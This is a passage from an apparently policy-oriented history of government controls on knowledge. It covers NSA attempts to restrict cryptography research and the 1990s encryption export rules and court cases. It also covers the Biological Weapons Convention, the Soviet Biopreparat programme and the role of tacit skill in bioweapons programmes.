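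Inman made his case in a public speech in January 1979, which was unusual for an agency that had almost never spoken openly. He said some people worried that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in Foley, 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*). The controls he described were milder than the nuclear ones. They would cover only a central core of critical information, the government would bear the burden of proof, judges would review its decisions, and anyone who lost money would be compensated.

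A much broader bill reached the House in May 1980. It would have let the Secretary of Defense ban the publication of information about munitions, including cryptographic devices, by putting that information on a list. Congress did not pass it. Timing probably mattered as well as politics. In 1946 the government already held most of the knowledge that the Atomic Energy Act restricted, but by 1979 anybody could read about public-key cryptography in a library.

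### Voluntary review of papers

The remaining option was voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Wallerstein says it had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Foley gives a figure of more than twenty, which may include the observers who attended its meetings.

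The group did not seek security clearances, so it had to accept on trust that publication could sometimes endanger national security. It rejected compulsory review, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. It recommended instead that authors send each manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to take part or, if they did, to accept the advice.

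Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

Authors had submitted 25 papers by March 1982, according to Foley. Wallerstein, writing later that year, counts about 46. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could slip through while the agency and the journal were both reading it. The worry was reasonable, because a review that handled dozens of ordinary papers well could still fail at its main purpose if it missed one like Diffie and Hellman's.

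Accounts conflict on how long the procedure lasted. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect, that the agency had asked for few changes, and that it seemed to have done no lasting harm to research. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that authors used it for about a decade, until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. The procedure may have remained available after most authors stopped using it. Neither account suggests that it slowed the field much.

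Private requests sometimes did stop publication. Cipher Deavours, a founder of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House Committee on Government Operations about three articles that went unpublished after the NSA intervened. A researcher at Bell Labs withdrew a study of how to break an obsolete cipher machine. Managers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, withheld a paper on prime numbers related to RSA. The third article was Deavours's own history of how Polish codebreakers had solved Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War. An official told him that it "would hurt us", and Deavours held it back, though he said he wanted a decent reason.

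Even this much cooperation depended on unusual conditions. Wallerstein pointed out that only a few dozen people, most of them colleagues, worked on cryptography, and that they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge their work. He thought officials would find it far harder to assess individual papers in most other fields.

### The key length of the DES standard

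The agency had more influence over commercial ciphers than over published research. In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards was preparing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public cipher for unclassified government data that it also recommended to businesses. IBM supplied the original design. Like older ciphers, DES uses a single secret key, which an attacker can find by trying every possibility. Each bit added to the key doubles the work. The 56-bit key in DES has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. The search would take 256 times as long with a 64-bit key and 1/256 as long with a 48-bit key.

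According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the Data Encryption Standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The National Research Council measures the reduction from an earlier IBM version with a 128-bit key. In 1979 Inman called the allegation that the agency weakened the standard "totally false", a statement that Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading, if not incorrect. Inman has since said that the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with the ability and determination to break codes. Diffie and Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a stronger standard.

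The agency also seems to have made DES stronger in one respect. Some of the changes it suggested protected the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. Few outsiders knew of the method, but IBM's designers had discovered it independently, and the company kept its design principles secret at the agency's request. Academic cryptographers did not publish the attack until about 1990, some sixteen years after IBM had found it.

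The Bureau issued DES in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. Manufacturers were reluctant to sell anything else because customers wanted equipment that worked together. Researchers remained free to invent stronger ciphers, but most users got DES, which had a 56-bit key. The government later applied similar pressure through export limits on encryption products.

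### How long the British secret lasted

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman published it, but the agency did not reveal their work until December 1997. James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, though he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson then worked out the equivalent of the key-agreement method in Diffie and Hellman's paper.

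| Discovery | Secret work at GCHQ | Open publication | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A cipher based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The Americans did this without access to the British work. Merkle had also devised a related scheme in 1974 as a student at Berkeley, before he joined Hellman's group. The six-year gap fits Clancy's guess about important ideas, which implies a 50% chance of rediscovery within just under seven years. But the three British results are so closely connected that they count as only one case. Differential cryptanalysis took more than twice as long to appear in the open literature, even though academics had been examining DES since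 its release.

The British disclosure partly supports Inman's 1980 claim to Congress that none of the academics' ideas was new to the government or its collaborators. The House committee had replied that this was virtually impossible to prove. But having the idea first did not help either government keep it secret, and GCHQ made little practical use of it at the time. For the last twenty years of its secrecy, Britain was concealing little more than the fact that it had the idea first.

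### Slow adoption

The NSA's main fear was that foreign governments would take up the new methods and make their messages unreadable. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that this happened much more slowly, and did less damage to national security, than he had expected. Strong systems became available, he said, but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Export figures are consistent with this. American companies sold only $800,000 worth of cryptographic devices abroad in the 1978 fiscal year and $1.8 million worth in 1979, nearly all of it equipment for keeping speech private. Hellman adds that people who did use strong cryptography often made mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

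If Inman is right, the attempts to restrict research contributed little to the delay, since the papers were available to anyone who wanted them. He may be understating the effect of other controls. As Foley points out, American companies had little incentive to develop strong products they could not sell abroad, so the licensing rules probably also held back supply.

Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would now want to know how quickly the academics could make their systems available to protect company secrets as well as government ones. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the harm weak commercial security can do.

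### The settlement for university research

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about how much the Soviet military was learning from American science. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a conference in California withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. The conference was about bubble memory, a new form of computer storage. The Chinese delegates were already travelling, so officials let them attend, but all the foreign scientists had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

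Less than a month earlier, the same department had told Congress that published technical data probably did little harm, because readers seldom absorb a technology without contact with the people who developed it. The argument is sound for tacit knowledge, and might even justify more concern about conferences than about journals. It is much weaker for cryptography, where readers of a single paper had produced a working cipher within months.

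In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, urged scientists in other sensitive fields to consider reviews like the cryptographers'. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. The Corson report, published that September with Wallerstein's account of cryptography as an appendix, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a substantial amount of militarily useful American technology, but that very little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. Far more came through spying and through legal and illegal purchases of equipment.

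The panel concluded that staying ahead would make the country more secure than secrecy, which would eventually weaken its science. It wanted most university research to be unrestricted, with classification where the need was clear. It accepted limited controls for a small grey area of fast-moving technologies that had direct military uses and would soon benefit the Soviet Union. Even there, it supported controls only if the Soviets could not easily get the same information from another country.

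President Reagan turned much of this into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not proprietary work or industrial development. The directive says these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, it must do so through classification. The directive still allows restrictions that Congress has put into law, including export controls.

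Export regulations contain a matching provision, the fundamental research exclusion, which generally exempts research meant for open publication. The Scientist's *Understanding Export Controls*, an article from the Cold War years, described this exemption for most academic work as a balance between conflicting purposes of government. A university can lose the exclusion by giving a sponsor the power to block publication, and a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets does not qualify. The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it, so a laboratory may still need a licence to share controlled technology that a company has supplied.

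The deemed export rule applies outside the exclusion, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The arms regulations that Meyer cited already worked much the same way. Without the exclusion, a university might need a licence to let foreign students attend a seminar. A 1980 study by the Betac Corporation, a Defense Department contractor, warned that strict enforcement on campuses would be very difficult and could backfire.

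The Corson report was only advice, but the policy that followed it has lasted. The Bush administration reaffirmed NSDD-189 in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so again in 2010. The directive, the exclusion and the deemed export rule were all in force in 2025 and probably still are in 2026. Congress wrote the principle behind deemed exports into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, while NSDD-189 is a presidential directive and the exclusion is a regulation. An administration could therefore withdraw the protection for open research more easily than it could abolish the rule on foreign researchers.

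## Export rules on encryption products, 1992–2000

The American government failed to control cryptography papers in the 1970s and 1980s, but it could still decide which products companies sold abroad. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) argues that the government used this power to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products, at home as well as overseas. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, because Whitfield Diffie had been at odds with the NSA since he helped invent public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that had to follow the rules. But a committee that included many former officials had reached much the same conclusion in 1996.

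### How the licensing worked

The State Department licensed exports of weapons on its Munitions List, and the Commerce Department kept a separate list of dual-use goods. Most encryption was on the Munitions List, which covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A spreadsheet program that could lock a file might therefore need the same kind of licence as a military cipher machine.

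A munitions licence specified the customer, which was awkward for software companies that sold through distributors and often didn't know the final buyer. The State Department could take as long as it liked, refuse on very general grounds and keep its reasons secret, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. Altman and McGlone, two lawyers who advised exporters, write in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence.

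Officials made exceptions for some uses. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and products that only checked passwords or detected altered messages moved to the Commerce list. But the same algorithm can often both check identities and encrypt messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee's review of the whole policy for Congress, gives the example of Kerberos, a program that checks who is logging in to a network and could also encrypt messages. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its cryptographic code, including the part it needed for checking identities, to avoid breaking the export rules.

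Diffie and Landau describe a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, that gave the software industry a faster route to export approval. A mass-market program could move to the Commerce list if it used either of two RSA Data Security ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Any public key used to exchange secret keys could have no more than 512 bits, and the program had to prevent users from changing any of these features. The State Department published the conditions in a newsletter, not in the official register of regulations, so it could alter them without consulting the public. The National Research Council committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

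### The arithmetic of key length

Short keys are vulnerable to a brute-force search, in which an attacker tries keys until one works. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit message in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the same computer would take to try every key of each length. On average, an attacker would find the right key about halfway through.

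| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

An attacker would have needed 65,536 of these computers, at a cost of about $5.4 billion, to search 56-bit keys in 15 days. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a specialised machine that had cost it less than $250,000. Even a computer a trillion times faster than the student's would need about 13 trillion years to search 128-bit keys.

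Diffie and Landau say that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which seems too fast. A French researcher who broke one in 1995 used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and still needed eight days to search just over half the keys. One of those workstations alone would have taken years. A 40-bit key would probably have stopped a casual snooper in 1992, but not a company or government willing to pay for the computers.

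Even weak encryption could have caused the NSA trouble if enough people had used it. As Diffie and Landau explain, interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select the messages worth recording, which it can't do if they are unreadable. The student's computer took eight days to break one message, so it would have broken fewer than fifty a year. The NSA presumably had much faster machines, but it also had far more messages to sort. Its bulk interception therefore depended on most people not encrypting at all.

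### PGP

The 40-bit limit restrained companies that wanted to sell a product legally, but it was much less effective against a program that its author gave away. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email security program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He combined well-known published methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the Internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation.

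Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was that MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface designed for easy scanning. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. The government did not challenge its publication, perhaps because it expected to lose a case about a printed book. By writing PGP, Zimmermann had shown that one programmer with no special training could turn openly published ideas into strong encryption.

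### The transfer to the Commerce Department

In 1993 the government tried a different approach, known as Clipper, which offered an 80-bit cipher stronger than DES but let federal agencies hold copies of the keys. Few people wanted it, but in 1996 the Clinton administration revived the idea as "key recovery" and used export permission to promote it.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the new policy into effect on 30 December. It moved all encryption products, except those designed for military use, to the Commerce list. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or sell products that let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. The Commerce Department would check their progress against agreed milestones every six months.

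Exporters gained less from the move than they might have expected, because President Clinton exempted encryption from the Commerce Department's usual duty to consider foreign availability. He determined that exports might do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. He also said that courts could not review the question without revealing classified information.

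The new rule was meant to separate encryption products from knowledge about encryption. The government said it controlled encryption software because of what the software could do on a computer, not because of any information it conveyed. A book of source code was therefore exempt, but the same code on a disk was not. Officials reserved the right to control printed code that a computer could scan.

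### Code as speech

The State Department let Philip Karn export a book containing the source code for several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. A federal district court in Washington upheld the decision because the government was concerned with how easily foreigners could use the disk, not with what the code expressed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the court later ordered a hearing on whether the disk was any more useful than the book for producing a working system.

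Daniel Bernstein, who had developed a cipher as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish its source code on the Internet. He sued without applying for a licence, arguing that requiring one violated his freedom of speech. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". The rules also set no firm time limit on disputes between agencies or on internal appeals, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

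The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a working tool. He pointed out that most people who used encryption code wanted to protect their messages, not to communicate with other programmers. The government asked for a rehearing, and in September the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but that panel never heard it. In January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original three judges because the export rules had changed. In February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. Diffie and Landau say the court then declared the case moot. The Congressional Research Service, writing in January 2001, mentions only that the case went back to the three judges.

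Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need licences for the programs. He taught encryption in his computer law class and, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. The district court ruled against him in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It accepted that national security might still justify restrictions, but said the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". It returned the case to the district court to consider under the new export rules.

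The firmest result of these cases is the Sixth Circuit's decision that source code counts as speech, at least for federal courts in that circuit. The decision did not bar the government from regulating it. The stronger ruling for Bernstein lost its force when the court that issued it withdrew it. As in the *Progressive* case, the government avoided a final ruling from a higher court, this time by relaxing its rules. The cases also left unclear how far the protection covers object code, the version of a program that computers run and people rarely read. AI model weights resemble object code more closely than source code.

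### Effects at home and abroad

The export rules did little to slow research. Diffie and Landau describe an explosion of papers, books and conferences after the 1970s, and say that most researchers ignored the law on publishing code. In October 2000 the US government announced Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, as its proposed replacement for DES, showing that research outside the United States was strong enough to compete.

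The export rules did weaken encryption in products, including those Americans used. In 1996 the web browser that Netscape sold in American shops supported 128-bit keys. Because foreigners could download the version it offered on the Internet, Netscape had to weaken the encryption in that one. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft was about to ship a version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Americans could replace it with something stronger, but the National Research Council committee expected many not to bother.

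American law did not limit encryption at home, but companies seldom made a strong version for the domestic market because about half their sales were abroad and it was expensive to market and support two versions of each product. Diffie and Landau add that a stronger American version would have told foreign customers they were getting second best. The FBI, which wanted to keep encryption under control, told the committee in 1995 that the controls had probably reduced American sales of encryption products and slowed their spread. The government's critics and one of its own agencies agree on this point, so it is probably right.

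The committee also concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms built encryption into general software. But most Americans didn't use encryption either, although they were free to. That suggests foreigners might not have used much even without the controls, which fits Bobby Inman's view that there was supply but no demand. The comparison is imperfect because the controls had also weakened the products available to Americans. The committee thought the most likely explanation was a combination of export controls and lack of interest.

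Netscape's browser shows roughly how long the delay was. Americans could buy the 128-bit version by February 1996, but most foreigners could not legally get encryption of that strength from an American company until the rules changed in January 2000, about four years later.

### Foreign products

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could easily buy encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. It thought the foreign products were about as good as the American ones, but it had brochures for more than 800 products and had obtained fewer than a tenth of them.

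The National Research Council committee examined some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes. An Israeli product let users choose a minimum key length of zero characters. One manual suggested that someone named Bill might use "billbum" as a key. American products weren't necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no skill in cryptography took less than two hours to get into protected files from four of eight popular American programs.

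The mathematics behind strong encryption was available worldwide, but few companies could build it securely into software that people wanted to use. American firms dominated the market for that software, so a rule on their exports could still affect much of the world. A determined foreigner could find strong encryption, as opponents of the rules pointed out, but many people who would have used it if it had come with their browser did not look for a separate program.

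The controls had much less effect on the governments whose messages the NSA most wanted to read. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some of their messages were already unbreakable in practice. Companies could also get around the rules legally. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would develop new encryption software themselves.

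### Why the controls ended

Online trade gave ordinary businesses a reason to want strong encryption. In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits. Products with longer keys seemed to cost no more to build or run, so buyers saw little reason to accept short keys.

Software was also becoming harder to control. A rule on finished products works best when an identifiable company makes them, but by the late 1990s scattered groups of programmers were developing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. If an American open-source program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it.

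The US government had hoped that other countries would adopt similar limits. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states, to exempt mass-market encryption from export controls only for keys of up to 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement in its own way. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, and many suspected that the United States was using it to spy on their companies. Diffie and Landau think this turned European governments against the American policy.

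More than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls. Diffie and Landau say the bill had passed all five committees that considered it and was headed to the full House when the administration gave in. But two of those committees had rewritten it to allow strict controls, so its prospects were worse than that record suggests. Even so, the White House had good reason to act first, since it could keep more control over a regulation than over a new law. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change on 16 September 1999, was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

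The military also had reason to want a change, because it was trying to save money by buying commercial software and the export rules discouraged companies from making that software secure enough. The court cases added pressure by threatening the legal basis for controlling source code. These causes are hard to separate, but the growth of the Internet probably mattered most. It created the demand for encryption that had been missing in Inman's time and made it much harder to stop copies of software from spreading.

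The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but needed a licence to sell those governments more specialised products. People who published open-source encryption code without charging a licence fee only had to tell the Bureau where the code was or send it a copy. Foreign employees of American companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption. The rules still barred exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. When the European Union freed encryption exports to its close trading partners that June, the United States relaxed its own rules further within weeks.

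### Weak ciphers left in use

The old limits weakened security long after the government dropped them. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. Developers had included the weak export ciphers so that American and foreign software could work together, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. It let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick many browsers and websites into using a 512-bit RSA key, the largest the 1992 conditions allowed. By then anyone could break such a key within hours on rented computers.

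Two months later another group disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key. Many websites shared the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections quickly. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old ciphers. But those ciphers existed because of the export rules, and the people they put at risk in 2015 included Americans whom the rules were supposed to protect.

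## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme that broke it

The export rules on encryption could slow its spread because a few large companies made the software most people used. Governments have no such product to control in biology. The same microbes, laboratories and equipment can be used to make vaccines or weapons, so the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans work according to its purpose. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale for almost twenty years. The disappointing results of its weapons programme are useful evidence on whether a lack of skill can hold back a government with plenty of money and equipment.

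### A ban on purposes

Article I bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bars them from having weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list specific microbes or techniques, and research is not among the activities it forbids. A laboratory can lawfully study how a dangerous disease spreads, and keep samples of the microbe, if it has a peaceful reason for the type and the quantity.

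The treaty's wording covers methods invented since 1972 without amendment. A weapon made with CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists introduced in 2012, would be just as illegal as one made with older methods. The ban also hinders medicine very little, whereas the American rules on nuclear information and cryptography restricted a good deal of peaceful work.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the same flask can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner plans to do with it. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses a book on biological weapons programmes by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American ones. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, calls the treaty's definition "almost a post-modern parody", because so much depends on whether the owner's lawyers can think of another excuse.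 He exaggerates a little, since no lawyer could explain away a bomb designed to spread disease, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with him about the underlying problem. Anyone watching a nuclear programme can look for uranium enrichment or plutonium production. She says that biology has no comparable stage, and that several attempts to draw a line between civilian and weapons work have failed.

The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation. Export officials who apply the catch-all rules can refuse a licence, but the Convention did not require a government to get permission before starting a suspicious project.

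### Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, more than two years before the Convention was signed, and kept only defensive research. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, credits the signing with ending the programme, but the United States had already decided to end it.

In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products but secretly worked on biological weapons. Some of the medical work was real, which made the cover convincing. A weapons scientist at a Biopreparat institute had an ordinary reason to handle dangerous microbes, order equipment and read foreign journals. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, put its staff at about 30,000. He also said he had assumed the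 Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side had a good way to reassure the other.

The armed forces ran their own laboratories alongside Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Nobody outside the country could check it, so the deaths were not enough to prove a violation. The question stayed open until the early 1990s, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

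In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the secret programme. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and left more suspicious, despite their hosts' denials. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and ordered the offensive work to stop. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit its laboratories, but the visits petered out within a few years and never reached the main military sites.

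The programme's output is uncertain. Eden repeats a 1998 newspaper report that the Soviet Union made "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria, but that figure came from a defector. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that the programme developed various weapons from well-known agents and made some important scientific discoveries. But in its last twenty years, despite having vastly more buildings, staff and money, it failed to produce a weapon based on a genetically engineered microbe.

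### The attempt to add inspections

Yeltsin's admission strengthened the case for inspectors. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

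The American objection about cheats follows from the purpose test. If permitted and forbidden work look alike, an inspector can walk through a weapons laboratory and see nothing unlawful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley nevertheless favours inspections, because she thinks they would harm a secret programme even if they proved nothing. Staff who expect a visit have to hide or interrupt their work, and she argues this does the most damage early on, while they are still learning. The 1991 visits give her view some support, since the visitors learned a good deal without finding proof. But the Soviet programme survived the visits, and it took a new president to order it closed.

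The members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention in 2022. According to the United Nations (2026), its task includes examining "possible legally-binding measures", and verification is one of seven subjects it has to cover. Its chairman put forward the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for a session that December, but delegates could not agree on it, according to a report from the meeting, CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Two more sessions followed in February and August 2026. The August session adopted only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and within a week the draft had reached its seventh revision.

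Much of the progress in August was on a less contentious idea, a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of NTI, a Washington non-proliferation group, describes agreement on some of the mechanism's reporting arrangements. Delegates remained far apart on transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse it. Both positions have a basis in the treaty, whose members promised to share biology for peaceful purposes and not to help anyone make weapons.

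The group had only five negotiating days left after August. The UN disarmament office's page for the final session, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, lists them as 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if the delegates finish, they can only make recommendations to a review conference in 2027, where any member can block a decision. A working inspection system is therefore probably years away.

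### Skill, organisation and trust

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that the hard part of making biological weapons is getting people to combine their knowledge. A programme can hire experts, buy good equipment and collect every relevant paper, and still fail because it organises and manages its staff badly. Many officials have instead assumed that these weapons are easy to make because the starting materials are cheap and the science is public.

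Part of her argument is that uranium and plutonium have predictable physical properties, while microbes are living things that change and respond to small differences in handling. Weapons makers have to keep them alive while altering them, producing them in bulk and dispersing them, and they learn many small adjustments that they rarely write down. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, explains that she separates two kinds of tacit knowledge. Scientists could put the first kind into words, but nobody notices that it needs saying until a colleague is at the bench. The second is too unconscious or too complicated to express, and newcomers learn it only by working with experienced people for a long time.

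A team therefore loses knowledge when its members leave or move. The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites. Specialists also could not easily switch fields, for example from virology to biochemistry. If the skill belongs to a group, a single defector or a stolen set of instructions conveys only part of it.

Soviet organisation made these problems worse. In the Stalin era, political attacks led by the biologist Trofim Lysenko had removed many competent scientists. The security service, the Communist Party and the official trade unions later kept representatives in every facility. Managers faced rigid plans and constant shortages, and some staff concentrated on following procedure or falsified their results. Institutes were far apart and knew little of one another's work, so a good director's solutions seldom reached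 the others. By the 1960s, the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier.

The American programme had different faults. It had no unified management, was repeatedly reorganised and never had much support from political leaders. After almost three decades it could research, produce and test biological weapons, but had not made one that the armed forces thought met their needs.

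South Africa's covert programme under apartheid failed for almost the opposite reason to the Soviet one. Political and military leaders left it alone, and according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself. She counts the programme as a failure, but Hymans disagrees because its main task was to supply poisons and similar weapons for assassinations, and death squads used them extensively. A lack of know-how that prevents mass killing may still do nothing to prevent assassinations.

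Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the most relevant example for terrorism. It had money, premises and several years to work undisturbed, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. It tried to develop several biological agents but never made a working biological weapon. The cult put loyalty ahead of competence in its staff, and they lost skills when the leaders moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. In 1995 the cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, which suggests that its members could carry out a fairly difficult technical project and that biology was harder for them, though one cult's record proves little about other groups.

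Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether Americans were calling biological weapons easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his organisation became interested in them because "the enemy drew our attention to them". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that governments should stop describing the weapons as simple and talk more about the difficulties. Alexander Montgomery, who also reviewed the book, suggests that if the weapons are so difficult to make, governments might do better to let their enemies waste their efforts. She replies that one group may manage what another cannot, and that American intelligence has a poor record of telling which groups are capable. Her reply is persuasive, but it also makes her evidence of the difficulties less reassuring.

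### What counts as failure

Her reviewers' most serious objection concerns what she counts as success. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and whose makers have developed a way to disperse the agent without destroying it. Hymans points out that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Years later, Soviet scientists were still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon. He suspects that killing large numbers of civilians is easier than meeting an army's requirements, because an indiscriminate attacker needs neither accuracy nor predictable timing.

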